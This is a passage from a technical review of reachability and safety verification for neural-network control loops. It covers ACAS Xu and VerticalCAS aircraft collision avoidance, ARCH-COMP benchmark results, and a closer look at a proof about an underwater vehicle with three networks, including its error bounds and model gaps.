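| 22.5 | 97.7 | 102.8 | 105.5 |
| 25.5 | 88.7 | 94.8 | 99.5 |
| 28.5 | 79.4 | 85.8 | 91.8 |

The first column matches the competition's worst-case results, and the second matches its results for the middle acceleration. The last column uses the strongest acceleration that any advisory allows. Even at that acceleration, an aircraft descending at 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second breaks the 100-foot rule, and descending faster would take it through the intruder's altitude. Four of the five falsified cases would therefore have failed with any network. In the fifth, the worst case at 22.5 feet per second, an immediate order to "strengthen" the climb, which prescribes $g/3$,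 would have been enough.

Breaking the rule does not mean a near collision either. After ten seconds the two aircraft are still 15 seconds away from meeting horizontally.

The original rule must hold for every choice the pilot makes, so one bad choice falsifies it. This leaves only the slowest descent unresolved. The worst-case proof does not settle it, because the acceleration that is worst in the current second may not be worst in the long run. A different acceleration leads to a different state, which may produce a different advisory and select a different network.

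### Closed-loop studies of ACAS Xu

When both aircraft fly at the same altitude, only five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks can run, one for each previous advisory. The advisories are to fly straight on or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons.

Clavière and colleagues studied every direction from which an intruder can come within 8,000 feet of an aircraft. They fixed the aircraft's speed at 700 feet per second and the intruder's at 600, and counted any distance under 500 feet as a collision. They divided the starting positions and headings into 198,764 cells. Where the proof failed, they split the cell into eight and tried again, up to twice. Their tool kept at most five boxes at a time, the lowest limit possible with five commands.

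After about 12 days on 24 processor cores, they had proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states, but for only about 75% of those where the intruder approached from the front left or front right. The results for the remaining states were inconclusive. Some of those states may be unsafe, since Bak and Tran found collisions with the same family of networks, although in encounters that began much farther apart.

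Manzanas Lopez and colleagues took the opposite approach and chose ten encounters in which the aircraft are on a collision course, such as a head-on approach and a chase from behind. In most of them the aircraft start 43,736 feet apart. The system issues an advisory every two seconds, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. In their earlier study, NNV ran out of memory when both coordinates of the aircraft's position were uncertain, so they varied only one. In their later study, one coordinate of the starting position could vary by 5,000 feet either way and the other by 200 feet.

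Two tools based on star sets, NNV and nnenum, both proved all ten encounters safe. NNV took about 39 hours per encounter on average, and nnenum took 172 seconds. One reason for the difference is that NNV divides the starting set in advance, while nnenum splits a set only where necessary. It first runs a quick approximate check of whether more than one advisory is possible, and switches to exact analysis only if so.

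The other reason is that NNV encloses the solutions of the nonlinear equations for the aircraft's motion, whereas nnenum simulates the motion within each set and derives a linear approximation. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give no bound on the error of this approximation, so NNV's slower result is the stronger proof. NNV can also enclose the motion between control steps. This matters in the head-on encounter, where the distance between the aircraft shrinks by up to 2,400 feet in one step, nearly five times the radius of the forbidden zone.

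The reachable set does split in these encounters. In one, the aircraft catches up with a slow intruder ahead. It passes on the left if it starts more than about 2,000 feet to the left of the intruder's line, and on the right otherwise. The reachable set separates into two paths with the intruder between them, and a single hull around both would have made the proof fail.

Decision boundaries also make the loop sensitive to tiny numerical differences. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran 1,000 random simulations of each encounter in both tools. In seven encounters, the aircraft's positions in the two tools differed by less than a millionth of a foot. When a faster intruder came from behind, they differed by 243 feet on average in one coordinate and by up to about 1,100 feet. The paths diverged after the tools issued different advisories at one step. Both paths were safe, but a proof about one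 implementation of a switched controller may not apply to the path another implementation takes.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues present their result as an improvement on the 75% that Clavière and colleagues reached for side approaches. The two results are not directly comparable, because ten patches of starting positions at long range are much easier to verify than every heading at 8,000 feet. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say the ten encounters are not meant to cover the whole state space, so their proofs do not contradict the collisions that Bak and Tran found.

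### A proof without a time limit

The VerticalCAS proofs in the competition cover ten seconds. Extending them would require more steps and more splits, and the reachable sets would become looser. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, avoids the time limit by not computing reachable sets. It starts from a rule for which commands are acceptable in which states, and a proof that any controller that follows the rule is safe forever.

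Car following is a simple example. A car closes a gap of $p$ metres at a relative speed of $v$ metres per second and can brake at $B$ metres per second squared. It can still avoid a crash if

$$v^2 \le 2Bp.$$

The rule permits a command only if this condition will still hold at the next decision. Suppose $B = 5$, $p = 25$, $v = 10$ and the controller decides once per second. Coasting for a second reduces the gap to 15 metres, which the rule permits because $100 \le 150$. Coasting for another second would reduce it to 5 metres, and since $100 > 50$, the car has to brake. Each permitted command leaves the condition true for the next decision, so the car stays safe however long the trip lasts. A condition that stays true in this way is called an invariant.

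The last step is to check that the network obeys the rule in every state that satisfies the invariant. This check covers only a single run of a network, but the result applies to the whole loop because the rule already accounts for the plant's motion. Approximation errors don't accumulate from step to step. Switching between networks doesn't multiply the sets of reachable states to track either, because each network gets its own check over all the states in which it might run.

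Such rules usually contain products and squares, while most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. To handle these rules, Teuber and colleagues developed Mosaic, which divides the input space into regions, replaces the curved conditions with linear approximations, and passes each region to nnenum. If nnenum reports a violation, Mosaic checks the original condition exactly in the surrounding region where the network is linear, so it can discard false alarms. For piecewise linear networks, it always gives the right answer if it has enough time. In the aircraft problem, simply rewriting the conditions could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

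Teuber and colleagues applied this to VerticalCAS networks with six hidden layers of 45 neurons, which are larger than the networks used in the competition. In their analysis, the intruder flies level and is between 6 and 40 seconds away. They left out the "clear of conflict" advisory and therefore one of the nine networks.

| Previous advisory | Result | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 |
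| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 |
| The six orders to climb or descend | All unsafe | 3.66 to 5.45 each |

For each unsafe network, the tool listed all the regions where the network breaks the rule, which number between 5,259 and 49,428. In one example, the system orders a climb and then switches to a descent, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. When the intruder climbs or descends, even the two good networks break the rule.

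The guarantee for unlimited time would cover the whole switched loop only if every network passed, because one bad advisory is enough to break the invariant. The two networks that passed have a narrower guarantee. If the starting state satisfies the invariant, their advice does not lead to a collision with a level-flying intruder.

For car following, the method gave a more complete result. About 3% of the inputs to the original controller led to unsafe commands. Teuber and colleagues retrained it with extra examples from the unsafe regions, and then proved it safe for unlimited time except at very small gaps. This took 124 seconds. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second on 0.009% of the states, and CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR reached no result even on that small set. Teuber and colleagues chose the settings for the other tools, though they tried 4 to 12 for each.

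The method needs a proved rule to start from. Researchers had already worked one out for aircraft encounters, but deriving one for a new kind of vehicle could be most of the work. A rule may also be stricter than necessary, so a network can fail the check even if it never causes an accident. Small loops would not be too large for the method, since the largest network that Teuber and colleagues verified has 270 hidden neurons and the AUV's three networks have 184 in total.

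### What the competition shows about present limits

The spacecraft-docking problem that CORA left undecided has linear equations of motion, only four state variables and a single network. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that falls as it nears its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to this nonlinear requirement, but the small safety margin seems to be another difficulty. In the worst starting state, the speed is 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so an over-approximation of just 2% would touch the unsafe set almost at once. JuliaReach could not solve the full problem either, but it proved the spacecraft safe in about 7 seconds when its developers halved the range of starting speeds. CORA has the separate problem that its computed set grows explosively.

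How engineers train a network can matter as much as which verification tool they use. In the navigation benchmark, a robot has to pass an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. The competition provides two controllers of the same size. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error, produced one. The other's training algorithm treated each state as uncertain and updated the weights using a set of possible states instead of a single point.

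| Tool | Ordinary training (s) | Robust training (s) |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 | 2.3 |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 | 22.5 |
| JuliaReach | Not proved | 7.6 |
| immrax | No result listed | 32.6 |

CORA could prove the ordinary controller safe only by repeatedly splitting the starting set. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 640 parts for the ordinary controller and 25 for the robust one. CORA's developers also created the training method, which may help explain why CORA gained most, but the other tools benefited too. These results cover only one pair of controllers on one task, and the competition has no similar pair for a switched loop.

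Frequent decisions also remain a problem. The controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof about ten seconds of motion has to cover 500 control steps. CORA completed the proof only when each starting range was cut to 40% of its width, and CROWN-Reach produced no result.

The tools made little progress between the 2025 and 2026 competitions. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the same 12 benchmarks as in 2026 and five tools, the four from 2026 and NNV. Sasaki and colleagues found that the results of the four returning tools were essentially unchanged. The main difference was speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time for a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. NNV did not take part in 2026, so that year's competition did not test the tool with the most published work on switched ACAS Xu networks.

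The benchmarks involve cars, aircraft, a drone, a spacecraft, a mobile robot and several balancing machines. No network has more than five hidden layers or a thousand neurons. In 11 of the 12 benchmarks, a single network computes the command from the plant's state. The other, VerticalCAS, switches between nine networks. None of the benchmarks has networks in series or involves an underwater vehicle.

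## What was proved about an underwater vehicle with three networks in the loop?

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proved, for three of four starting situations, that a model of an AUV with three neural networks in series passes an obstacle without coming within 2 metres of its centre. The fourth attempt was inconclusive. They presented the study at the 2020 IEEE Security and Privacy Workshops. The paper is short, and several points that affect how to read the results are clear only from the printed algorithm and the coordinates of the test runs.

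### The simulated vehicle

The vehicle's mission is to inspect a pipeline while avoiding obstacles. The study ran the vehicle only in simulation, using the UUV Simulator, a package for the robot simulator Gazebo. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues added water disturbances and randomly placed objects to the simulator.

The controller's two inputs are the distance $d$ to the obstacle and the closest point of approach $c$. If the obstacle lies $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ metres from the vehicle along the two map axes, and the vehicle's heading is $\psi$, then for an obstacle ahead

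$$d = \sqrt{\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2}, \qquad c = |\Delta y \cos\psi - \Delta x \sin\psi|.$$

The controller learned with vanilla policy gradient, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes an action more likely if high rewards tend to follow it. Every change of heading reduced the reward unless there was an obstacle ahead. In that case, the penalty depended on the closest point of approach, and the reward favoured turning.

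A normalisation function turns the controller's four raw values into a desired heading change and a desired speed. A low-level PID controller, a standard feedback rule, then drives the actuators to correct the gap between the desired and actual values.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues considered reachability analysis of this system intractable because the sonars, the normalisation function and the PID controller are all nonlinear. This judgement is reasonable, but they report no failed attempt at the analysis.

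### The model they verified instead

They kept the controller and replaced everything else.

| In the simulator | In the verified model | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Sonars | ReLU network $S$ | 3 inputs, 7 hidden layers of 10 neurons, 2 outputs |
| Learned controller | The same ReLU network, $F$ | 2 inputs, 2 hidden layers of 32 neurons, 4 outputs |
| Normalisation function | ReLU network $N$ | 4 inputs, 3 hidden layers with 50 neurons in all, 2 outputs |
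| PID controller and vehicle | Linear plant | 8 state variables, 2 inputs, 3 outputs |

The sensor network $S$ computes the distance and the closest point of approach from the vehicle's position and the obstacle's location, not from sonar echoes, so its piecewise linear function must approximate a square root and some products. In the text, only the vehicle's two position coordinates go back into the loop. But the closest point of approach also depends on the heading, and both the plant's output and the network's input have three entries, so the third is presumably the heading.

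The plant combines the linear equation $x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)$ with an output equation, $y(k) = Cx(k) + Eu(k)$. The four matrices have 110 coefficients. (The last matrix is $D$ in the study, but that letter also stands for the unsafe set.) To find the coefficients, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues steered the simulated vehicle through various manoeuvres, recorded its motion at fixed intervals and fitted the matrices to the recordings. The recorded inputs were the commands to the PID controller, so the fitted plant includes both the controller and the vehicle. The simulated vehicle held a constant depth, so they could leave out vertical motion.

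In a test on a different scenario, the plant model's position was off by about 0.6 metres on average. The vehicle is 2 metres long and travels at about 1.5 metres per second. The paper gives no error figure for either of the two surrogate networks.

### The algorithm, line by line

The algorithm starts from the matrices, the three networks, a set $I$ of starting states, the unsafe set $D$ and a maximum number of steps. It then works as follows:

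1. Set $X_1 = I$ and store it as the first reachable set.
2. Compute the plant's output set, $Y_k = CX_k$.
3. Compute the sensor network's output set, $S_{out} = S(Y_k)$.
4. Compute the controller's raw values, $F_{out} = F(S_{out})$.
5. Compute the commands, $N_{out} = N(F_{out})$. The result is a list of star sets $N^1_{out}, N^2_{out}, \dots$, each containing possible pairs of heading change and speed.
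6. For every star set in the list, compute the next states, $X^j_{k+1} = AX_k + BN^j_{out}$.
7. Replace all the sets $X^j_{k+1}$ with their interval hull, $X_{k+1}$.
8. Store $X_{k+1}$. If it overlaps $D$, stop. Otherwise return to line 2 for the next control step.

Line 2 leaves out the term $Eu(k)$ because the command $u(k)$ is unknown until line 5. The result is therefore correct only if $E$ is zero.

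This algorithm differs from one for a single network in lines 3 to 5. The analysis does not enclose the signals between the networks, so it keeps the relation between the distance and the closest point of approach, and later the relations among the four raw values. The number of star sets can grow at each of these lines, but line 7 reduces it to one, so the growth never carries over to the next control step.

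The check in line 8 comes after the merging, so it would fail if the separate pieces went around opposite sides of the obstacle, as in the V-shaped example.

The star-set method is exact for the vehicle's networks, but the reachable set it computes for the loop is an over-approximation because of line 7. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues explain this in the paper's text, although their abstract describes the method as exact for all of the vehicle's components.

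### Which hull, and does the command stay tied to the state?

The text describes the merging in line 7 as a convex hull, but the algorithm specifies an interval hull, which is a box. The box is never smaller than the convex hull and is usually larger. The figures show the reachable states as boxes, and the text mentions taking "position intervals" from the plant's output. These details suggest that the box was used, but they are not conclusive, since a program can plot a box around any set.

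NNV's star-set class has one function for the convex hull and another that returns the lowest and highest value of each variable, according to *Set Representations* in the current documentation from Verivital, the group that maintains the toolbox.

More importantly, line 6, if read literally, adds every command in $N^j_{out}$ to every state in $X_k$, including states in which the networks would never give that command. The computed sets may therefore grow at every step even if the controller steadily corrects the vehicle's course.

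NNV can keep the link if the star set that enters the sensor network still has the weights of $X_k$, as in the emergency-braking study by Tran and colleagues. But if the program builds a new box from the position intervals before calling the sensor network, the box's weights are unrelated to those of $X_k$.

The scripts for the AUV study are public. According to Verivital's *Matlab Toolbox for Neural Network Verification*, the NNV repository has a folder with the code for publications that use the tool. Reading the scripts' main loop would settle both questions. The answers don't affect the three proofs, because a box and a lost link can only make the computed sets larger, but they matter for the inconclusive case, which a tighter analysis might resolve.

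### Four encounters with an obstacle

The obstacle is a box with edges 1 metre long, and the vehicle's position must stay more than 2 metres from the box's centre at every step. If that position is the middle of the vehicle, the nose can be 1 metre closer. The box's corners are 0.7 metres from its centre, so the gap between the vehicle and the box is then at least 0.3 metres.

The algorithm checks the rule only once per second. At 1.5 metres per second, a vehicle moving in a straight line could cut up to 15 centimetres into the forbidden circle between two checks.

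Manzanas Lopez and colleagues took each starting point from a path the vehicle had followed in the simulator. They estimated the eight state variables at that point and let each vary by up to 0.0001 either way. The table's two columns of distances are calculated from the starting positions, headings and obstacle locations they published.

| Experiment | Distance to the obstacle's centre at the start (m) | Closest approach if the vehicle held its course (m) | Result |
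|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.8 | 8.2 | Safe, passes the obstacle after 24 seconds |
| 2 | 48.9 | 0.4 | Safe, passes the obstacle after 30 seconds |
| 3 | 16.9 | 3.6 | Inconclusive at step 11 |
| 4 | 30.9 | 3.7 | Safe, passes the obstacle after 29 seconds |

Experiment 2 has the most informative of the three proofs. It is the only one of the four experiments in which the vehicle would have broken the rule by going straight, so the controller had to turn it, and the proof shows that the controller does. In Experiment 1, the vehicle needs little or no correction.

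In Experiment 4, the vehicle would have passed 3.7 metres from the centre if it had not turned, but the controller keeps it at least 12 metres away. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues explain that the controller learned to change heading as little as possible while getting as far from the obstacle as possible. They add that this behaviour could be undesirable and shows how much depends on the design of the reward. A wide detour is safe under the 2-metre rule, but it may cause an inspection vehicle to lose sight of its pipeline.

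They consider the four scenarios representative of a wide range of encounters. The controller receives only the distance and the closest point of approach, so they argue that each result carries over to any situation with the same two values. This is true of the controller's next output but not of the path that follows, because the plant would take two vehicles with the same values to different places if they were turning at different rates. The linear plant also adds the same term $Bu$ for a given command whatever the vehicle's heading, although a real vehicle moves in the direction it is pointing.

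The experiments also leave out obstacles clearly to the right of the vehicle's course. The obstacle is to the left in Experiments 1, 3 and 4, and almost straight ahead in Experiment 2. The networks and the fitted plant aren't necessarily symmetric, so a proof for an obstacle on the left doesn't cover its mirror image.

### The inconclusive case

The study seems to contradict itself about Experiment 3. It labels the scenario unsafe in the heading, describes the result as inconclusive in the text, and states in the figure caption that the vehicle passes the obstacle after 11 seconds. The last two statements may be compatible. On its original course, the vehicle would be level with the obstacle after 16.5 metres, which takes 11 seconds at 1.5 metres per second. So it was probably just passing the obstacle when the computed set around the vehicle reached into the forbidden circle.

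The result is inconclusive because Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report no run of the model that enters the circle. They could next simulate the model from many points in the starting set, which would take little computation. If no run entered the circle, they could divide the starting set into smaller parts or check the pieces before merging them.

Experiments 3 and 4 use the same obstacle, and the original course misses it by almost the same distance in both. The main difference is that the vehicle starts 17 metres away in one and 31 metres away in the other. The proof succeeded over 29 steps from the farther start but failed at the eleventh step from the nearer one, so accumulated error over time is unlikely to be the main reason for the failure. More likely, the vehicle had too little room to turn away from the nearer start, which left less space for slack in the computed set.

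The appendix almost certainly misprints the range of the first state variable for this experiment. It gives −0.0443 to 0.0441, which is 442 times as wide as the stated width of 0.0002. A minus sign in front of the second number would make the width correct. If the program contains the same error, that alone could explain the inconclusive result, so it is worth checking.

### How large were the starting sets?

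Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note that the state variables have no direct physical meaning, so a variation of 0.0001 in them may not be negligible. They don't print the matrix $C$ that converts the variables into positions, but their published numbers allow a rough estimate.

Suppose the first position coordinate is $\sum_i c_i x_i$, where the $c_i$ are one row of $C$. At the start of Experiment 3 this coordinate is −1,933 metres, although no state variable is larger than about 0.0442 in size. The coefficients must therefore be very large:

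$$\sum_i |c_i| \ \ge\ \frac{1933}{0.0442} \approx 43{,}700.$$

If every state variable can vary independently by 0.0001, the coordinate can vary by $0.0001 \sum_i |c_i|$, which is at least 4.4 metres in either direction. All four experiments use the same matrix, so their starting sets would each be at least this wide along that axis.

This estimate assumes that the model gives positions in the published coordinates and that the program adds no fixed offset afterwards. In Experiments 1, 3 and 4, the coordinate divided by the first state variable is always between 43,200 and 43,800. This supports the assumption, because the variable seems to account for most of the coordinate.

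If the estimate is right, the three proofs cover much more than a single starting point. The estimate would also help explain Experiment 3. A vehicle that started 4.4 metres further back along that axis, with the same heading, would pass only 2.2 metres from the obstacle's centre if it didn't turn. The uncertainty in the starting position would use up most of the margin before the algorithm added any error.

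The misprinted interval would then correspond to nearly 4 kilometres of possible positions. A starting set that wide would likely have touched the obstacle long before the eleventh step, so the error is probably only in the printed appendix.

The large coefficients would also make the choice of hull matter more. A box includes points where all eight variables are at their limits together, even if no real state is, and the conversion to positions adds up the eight errors. An extra 0.0001 in every variable would widen the position range by at least 4.4 metres in each direction.

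### What the study shows about joining networks

The study shows that carrying exact sets through three networks with 184 hidden neurons in total can be feasible for up to 30 control steps, as long as the sets are merged once per step. The method needed no hand-written requirements for the signals between the networks and no new theory. It adds two lines to the usual algorithm for one network, one for the sensor network and one for the normalising network.

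Manzanas Lopez and colleagues conclude that their method is scalable and efficient. The evidence is thin, because they report neither running times nor the number of star sets, and they tested only one size of variation in the state variables. They also didn't run the same loop with a box between the networks, so the study doesn't show how much precision the exact sets gained, or whether the extra computation was needed to prove the three scenarios.

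NNV has since made loops like this easier to set up. An automated emergency braking example included with the tool also contains several networks, and Verivital explained in an older guide that it therefore needed a custom control loop. In Verivital's current tutorial, *Control Systems*, the user builds one controller from a chain of four blocks, which scale the inputs, run the learned controller, convert its output into a braking command and scale that command. NNV then treats the chain as a single network and analyzes it together with a discrete linear plant over 50 control steps.

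The AUV's networks could be joined in the same way. Together, $S$, $F$ and $N$ form one network with 12 hidden layers, three inputs and two outputs, and the first layer's constants can include the obstacle's fixed position. The standard closed-loop classes in Verivital's *Neural Network Control Systems*, which each accept one controller and one plant, would then be enough.

### What has happened to the proposed extensions

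Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed extending the work to nonlinear systems whose networks use smooth functions, such as the sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent (tanh), instead of the ReLU. They also proposed handling plants that move in continuous time and studying other underwater tasks, in particular how well the vehicle follows a pipe while avoiding obstacles.

Software exists for the first two. *NNV 2.0*, by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, lists sigmoid and tanh among the supported functions, and linear and nonlinear differential equations among the supported plants. Its control example is a car with adaptive cruise control. The current tutorial's examples include cruise control, emergency braking and an inverted pendulum, but no underwater vehicle.

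Applying these features to the AUV would require a new plant model as well as a new run of the tool. The fitted linear plant includes the PID controller, so a physics-based model of the vehicle would need separate equations for that controller. The computation would also take longer. The cruise-control tutorial covers 5 seconds in 500 integration steps of 0.01 seconds. A 30-second encounter would need 3,000 steps of that size, although a slow underwater vehicle might allow larger steps.

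A year later, Ruchkin and colleagues carried out part of the third extension with an AUV that follows a pipeline and has to stay within a certain distance of it. They used a different simulator, which the defence company Northrop Grumman helped them develop. Their safety rule covers only the distance to the pipeline, so the study doesn't combine pipe-following with obstacle avoidance.

*Modeling and Safety Analysis of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles Behaviors* (2024) takes a different approach to AUV safety. It proposes modelling the vehicle's behaviour with timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks attached, to produce specifications for testing and validating controllers. This can help engineers decide what a vehicle should do and when, but it doesn't compute what a neural network will command.

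There appears to be no published proof for an underwater vehicle that combines several networks in series with a nonlinear, continuous-time plant. There also appears to be none that covers both following a pipe and avoiding an obstacle on the same run. The two tasks can conflict, as the 12-metre detour in Experiment 4 suggests. A proof of both would have to show that the vehicle turns far enough to miss the obstacle but stays close enough to inspect the pipe.

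## How much does a proof about the model say about the real vehicle?

The 2020 proofs cover a model made of a linear equation and three small networks. The model approximates a simulated vehicle, which in turn approximates a real vehicle that the study never tested in the water. The proofs apply to the real vehicle only if someone bounds the error in both approximations. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report the average error of the plant model, which covers part of the first approximation, but give no figure for the second.

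### Is the margin larger than the error?

If positions refer to the middle of the vehicle, a vehicle at the 2-metre limit with its nose pointing at a corner of the obstacle has only about 0.3 metres between its nose and that corner. The plant model's position was off by about 0.6 metres on average, so a vehicle could stay within the rules in the model and still hit the obstacle in the simulator. A vehicle passing side-on has more room, because half its width extends towards the obstacle instead of half its length.

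Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call the error relatively small for a vehicle of this size and speed, but it should be compared with the distance between the computed sets and the limit. In Experiment 4 the vehicle stays at least 12 metres from the obstacle's centre, 10 more than the rule requires, so an error of 0.6 metres doesn't affect the conclusion. The text doesn't give the corresponding distance for Experiment 2, the one encounter where the vehicle had to turn to stay safe, so a reader would have to measure it on the plot. The proof is much stronger evidence that the real vehicle is safe if that distance is 5 metres than if it is 2.3, only 0.3 metres above the limit.

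The 0.6 metres is also an average over one recorded path, not an upper limit. In that test, the model received the same commands as the simulated vehicle, but when the controller is in the loop, an error in position also changes the next command. The controller has no fixed course to return to, so it is not guaranteed to remove a sideways error.

### Surrogate networks without an error bound

Even a small error in either surrogate can matter if it repeats. Suppose the rescaling surrogate turns the vehicle 0.01 radians (about half a degree) too far at every step. At 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle would be about 7 metres off course after 30 steps, unless the controller reacted to the drift.

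The remedy is to prove a bound on the error and add it to the sets. If the surrogate $S$ never differs from the original component by more than $\varepsilon_S$ in any output, and $N$ never by more than $\varepsilon_N$, the algorithm computes

$$S_{out} = S(Y_k) \oplus [-\varepsilon_S, \varepsilon_S], \qquad N_{out} = N(F_{out}) \oplus [-\varepsilon_N, \varepsilon_N],$$

where $\oplus$ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other. A star set needs only one extra basis vector per output for this. The controller then has to cope with every reading that the original component could have produced.

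Testing the surrogate at many points doesn't give such a bound by itself, because the error may be larger between the points. It does if both functions have limited slopes. Suppose the original changes by at most $L_T$ per unit of input and the surrogate by at most $L_S$. If every input lies within $h$ of a tested point, the error is at most

$$\varepsilon = (\text{largest error at a tested point}) + (L_T + L_S)\,h.$$

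For example, at a fixed heading, the true distance changes by at most 1 metre per metre travelled. If the slope of the network's distance output is at most 2 and the test points form a grid with a spacing of 5 centimetres, $h$ is about 3.5 centimetres and the second term is about 11 centimetres. Testing on such a grid is practical because the sensor surrogate has only three inputs. However, the resulting bound is on the error relative to the geometric formula for distance, and a real sonar network works from echoes, which are much harder to describe.

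Other work on reachability already uses proven error bounds this way. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) trains a network to approximate a function whose level sets describe the reachable set, and proves that the network's error is at most $\varepsilon$. Shifting the level by $\varepsilon$ in one direction gives a set guaranteed to contain the true reachable set, and shifting it in the other direction gives a set guaranteed to lie inside the true set.

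### Does the plant model cover what the vehicle did?

Ordinary model fitting makes the average error small but does not bound how far the real system can deviate from the model, as Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*. They keep the fitted equations and add uncertainty to the starting state, the inputs, the motion and the measurements. A linear program then finds the smallest uncertainty with which the model covers all recorded behaviour.

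A model can "cover" a vehicle's recorded behaviour in two senses, which a made-up example illustrates. A model predicts a vehicle's position, and on a recorded run the vehicle was 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3 metres ahead of the prediction after one, two and three steps. If the model allows an extra push of up to $\alpha$ metres per step, its reachable set extends $\alpha$, $2\alpha$ and $3\alpha$ metres from the prediction. With $\alpha = 0.15$, all three recorded positions lie in these sets, a property called reachset conformance. Trace conformance is stricter and requires a single run of the model to match the whole recording. This takes an $\alpha$ of at least 0.2, because the vehicle gained 0.2 metres on the prediction in the second step alone.

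The difference matters in a feedback loop. With $\alpha = 0.15$, the model cannot be 0.1 metres ahead at one step and 0.3 at the next, but the real vehicle was. Its controller would have chosen the second command after reading 0.1. The model might never combine that command with a position 0.3 metres ahead, so a proof about the loop could fail to cover where the vehicle goes. Engineers can avoid this by requiring trace conformance of the plant, or by recording the whole loop with its controller running and testing the model of the whole loop against those recordings.

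Future runs may still differ from the recorded ones. For $n$ recorded runs and $d$ adjustable sizes of uncertainty, Lützow and colleagues prove that the model covers a new run with an average probability of at least

$$1 - \frac{d}{n+1}.$$

They also prove a stronger bound that holds with a chosen confidence. For a pendulum with $d = 5$, 500 runs are enough for the bound to cover at least 95% of new runs, with less than a one-in-a-million chance that it covers fewer. Covering 98% with the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs. The bounds still held for a simulated pendulum 5% longer than the model assumed, because the added uncertainty was large enough to account for the difference.

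The AUV's plant model would have $d = 21$ if every starting state variable, command, disturbance and output had its own adjustable size. An average coverage of 99% would then take 2,099 runs, or about 17 hours of driving at 30 seconds per run. That much driving is easy to simulate but would be expensive at sea. Even then, up to one encounter in a hundred could leave the sets on which the safety proof relies.

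These probabilities hold only if the new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) warns that this condition fails when engineers record data with exploratory inputs before they design the controller, and that controllers built for performance often operate at their input limits. The AUV study has this weakness because its plant data came from a series of varied manoeuvres, not from runs under the learned controller. The data also came from the simulator, so even a perfect score on this test would not be evidence of how a real hull and real thrusters behave.

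### Currents and other disturbances

The simulator included water disturbances, but the verified model has no term for them. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, show how to include them. In slightly adapted notation, their loop is

$$x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + c + w(k), \qquad y(k) = Cx(k) + \nu(k),$$

where $c$ is a known outside influence, $w$ is a disturbance to the motion and $\nu$ is sensor noise. The analysis needs only upper and lower limits on $w$ and $\nu$, not their probabilities. It widens the network's input range by the sensor noise, bounds the command by linear functions of the reading, and takes the worst disturbance separately for each side of the next set. For a drone with six state variables, the sets remained useful over 12 steps with both kinds of noise, and took about 5 seconds to compute.

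For the AUV, a current of up to 0.1 metres per second in any direction would expand the set of possible positions by 0.1 metres in every direction at each step. If the controller didn't correct for this drift, it could reach 3 metres after 30 steps. The model's eight state variables have no direct physical meaning, so it isn't obvious how to add a current to them. One option is to give the model two extra variables that record the accumulated drift, and add them to the computed position before the sensor network receives it. This assumes that the current carries the vehicle along but doesn't otherwise affect how it responds to commands.

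If the assumed limits on the disturbance are too low, the proof doesn't apply on a rough day, and if they are too high, the proof may fail even though the vehicle is safe. Rober, Mahesh and colleagues (2023), in *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances*, estimate the disturbance from recent measurements while the vehicle is moving. When they tested this on a small surface boat and cut its thrusters to 30% of their commanded output, the boat slowed from 1 to 0.7 metres per second and the computed sets shortened to match. Computing twenty sets, covering 8 seconds, took about a millisecond.

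The guarantee assumes that the current estimate is accurate and that the disturbance changes by only a limited amount per step. Both assumptions are less likely to hold after a sudden failure, so the guarantee is weakest just after one. In a simulated run, the thrusters lost half their power at second 4, and the estimate had settled by second 12.

### Between two checks

With one check per second, the vehicle can cut into the forbidden circle unnoticed. If it is exactly 2 metres from the centre at two successive checks and travels 1.5 metres in a straight line between them, its distance halfway is

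$$\sqrt{2^2 - 0.75^2} \approx 1.85 \text{ metres}.$$

In the worst case, this halves the 0.3 metres of clearance.

A larger forbidden circle closes this gap without any new method. If the path is straight, staying at least $\sqrt{2^2 + 0.75^2} \approx 2.14$ metres from the circle's centre at each check keeps the vehicle at least 2 metres away in between. If the path may curve, a radius of 2.75 metres is enough, because the vehicle is always within half a second, and so within 0.75 metres, of its position at a check. Both figures use the average speed of 1.5 metres per second, but a proof would have to use the highest speed. The other remedy is to bound the motion between checks, as tools that work with differential equations can do. The fitted AUV model doesn't allow this, because it has no equation for what happens within a second.

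Frequent commands cause a different problem, as with the emergency-braking car, because every extra step adds approximation error. Control engineers usually prefer them all the same, since the controller then works with fresher readings. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, therefore analyse a controller that acts continuously:

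1. They divide the state space into cells and, for each cell, simulate some runs to see where the system goes in a short time. A somewhat larger region encloses these runs.
2. In that region they fit a linear function to the network and add an interval that covers the largest difference between the two. Network verifiers can check this interval.
3. A reachability tool follows the linear system, including the interval, and lists the cells it can reach.
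4. If the computed motion leaves the region at any moment, the linear function may no longer be valid. They then enlarge the region and repeat.

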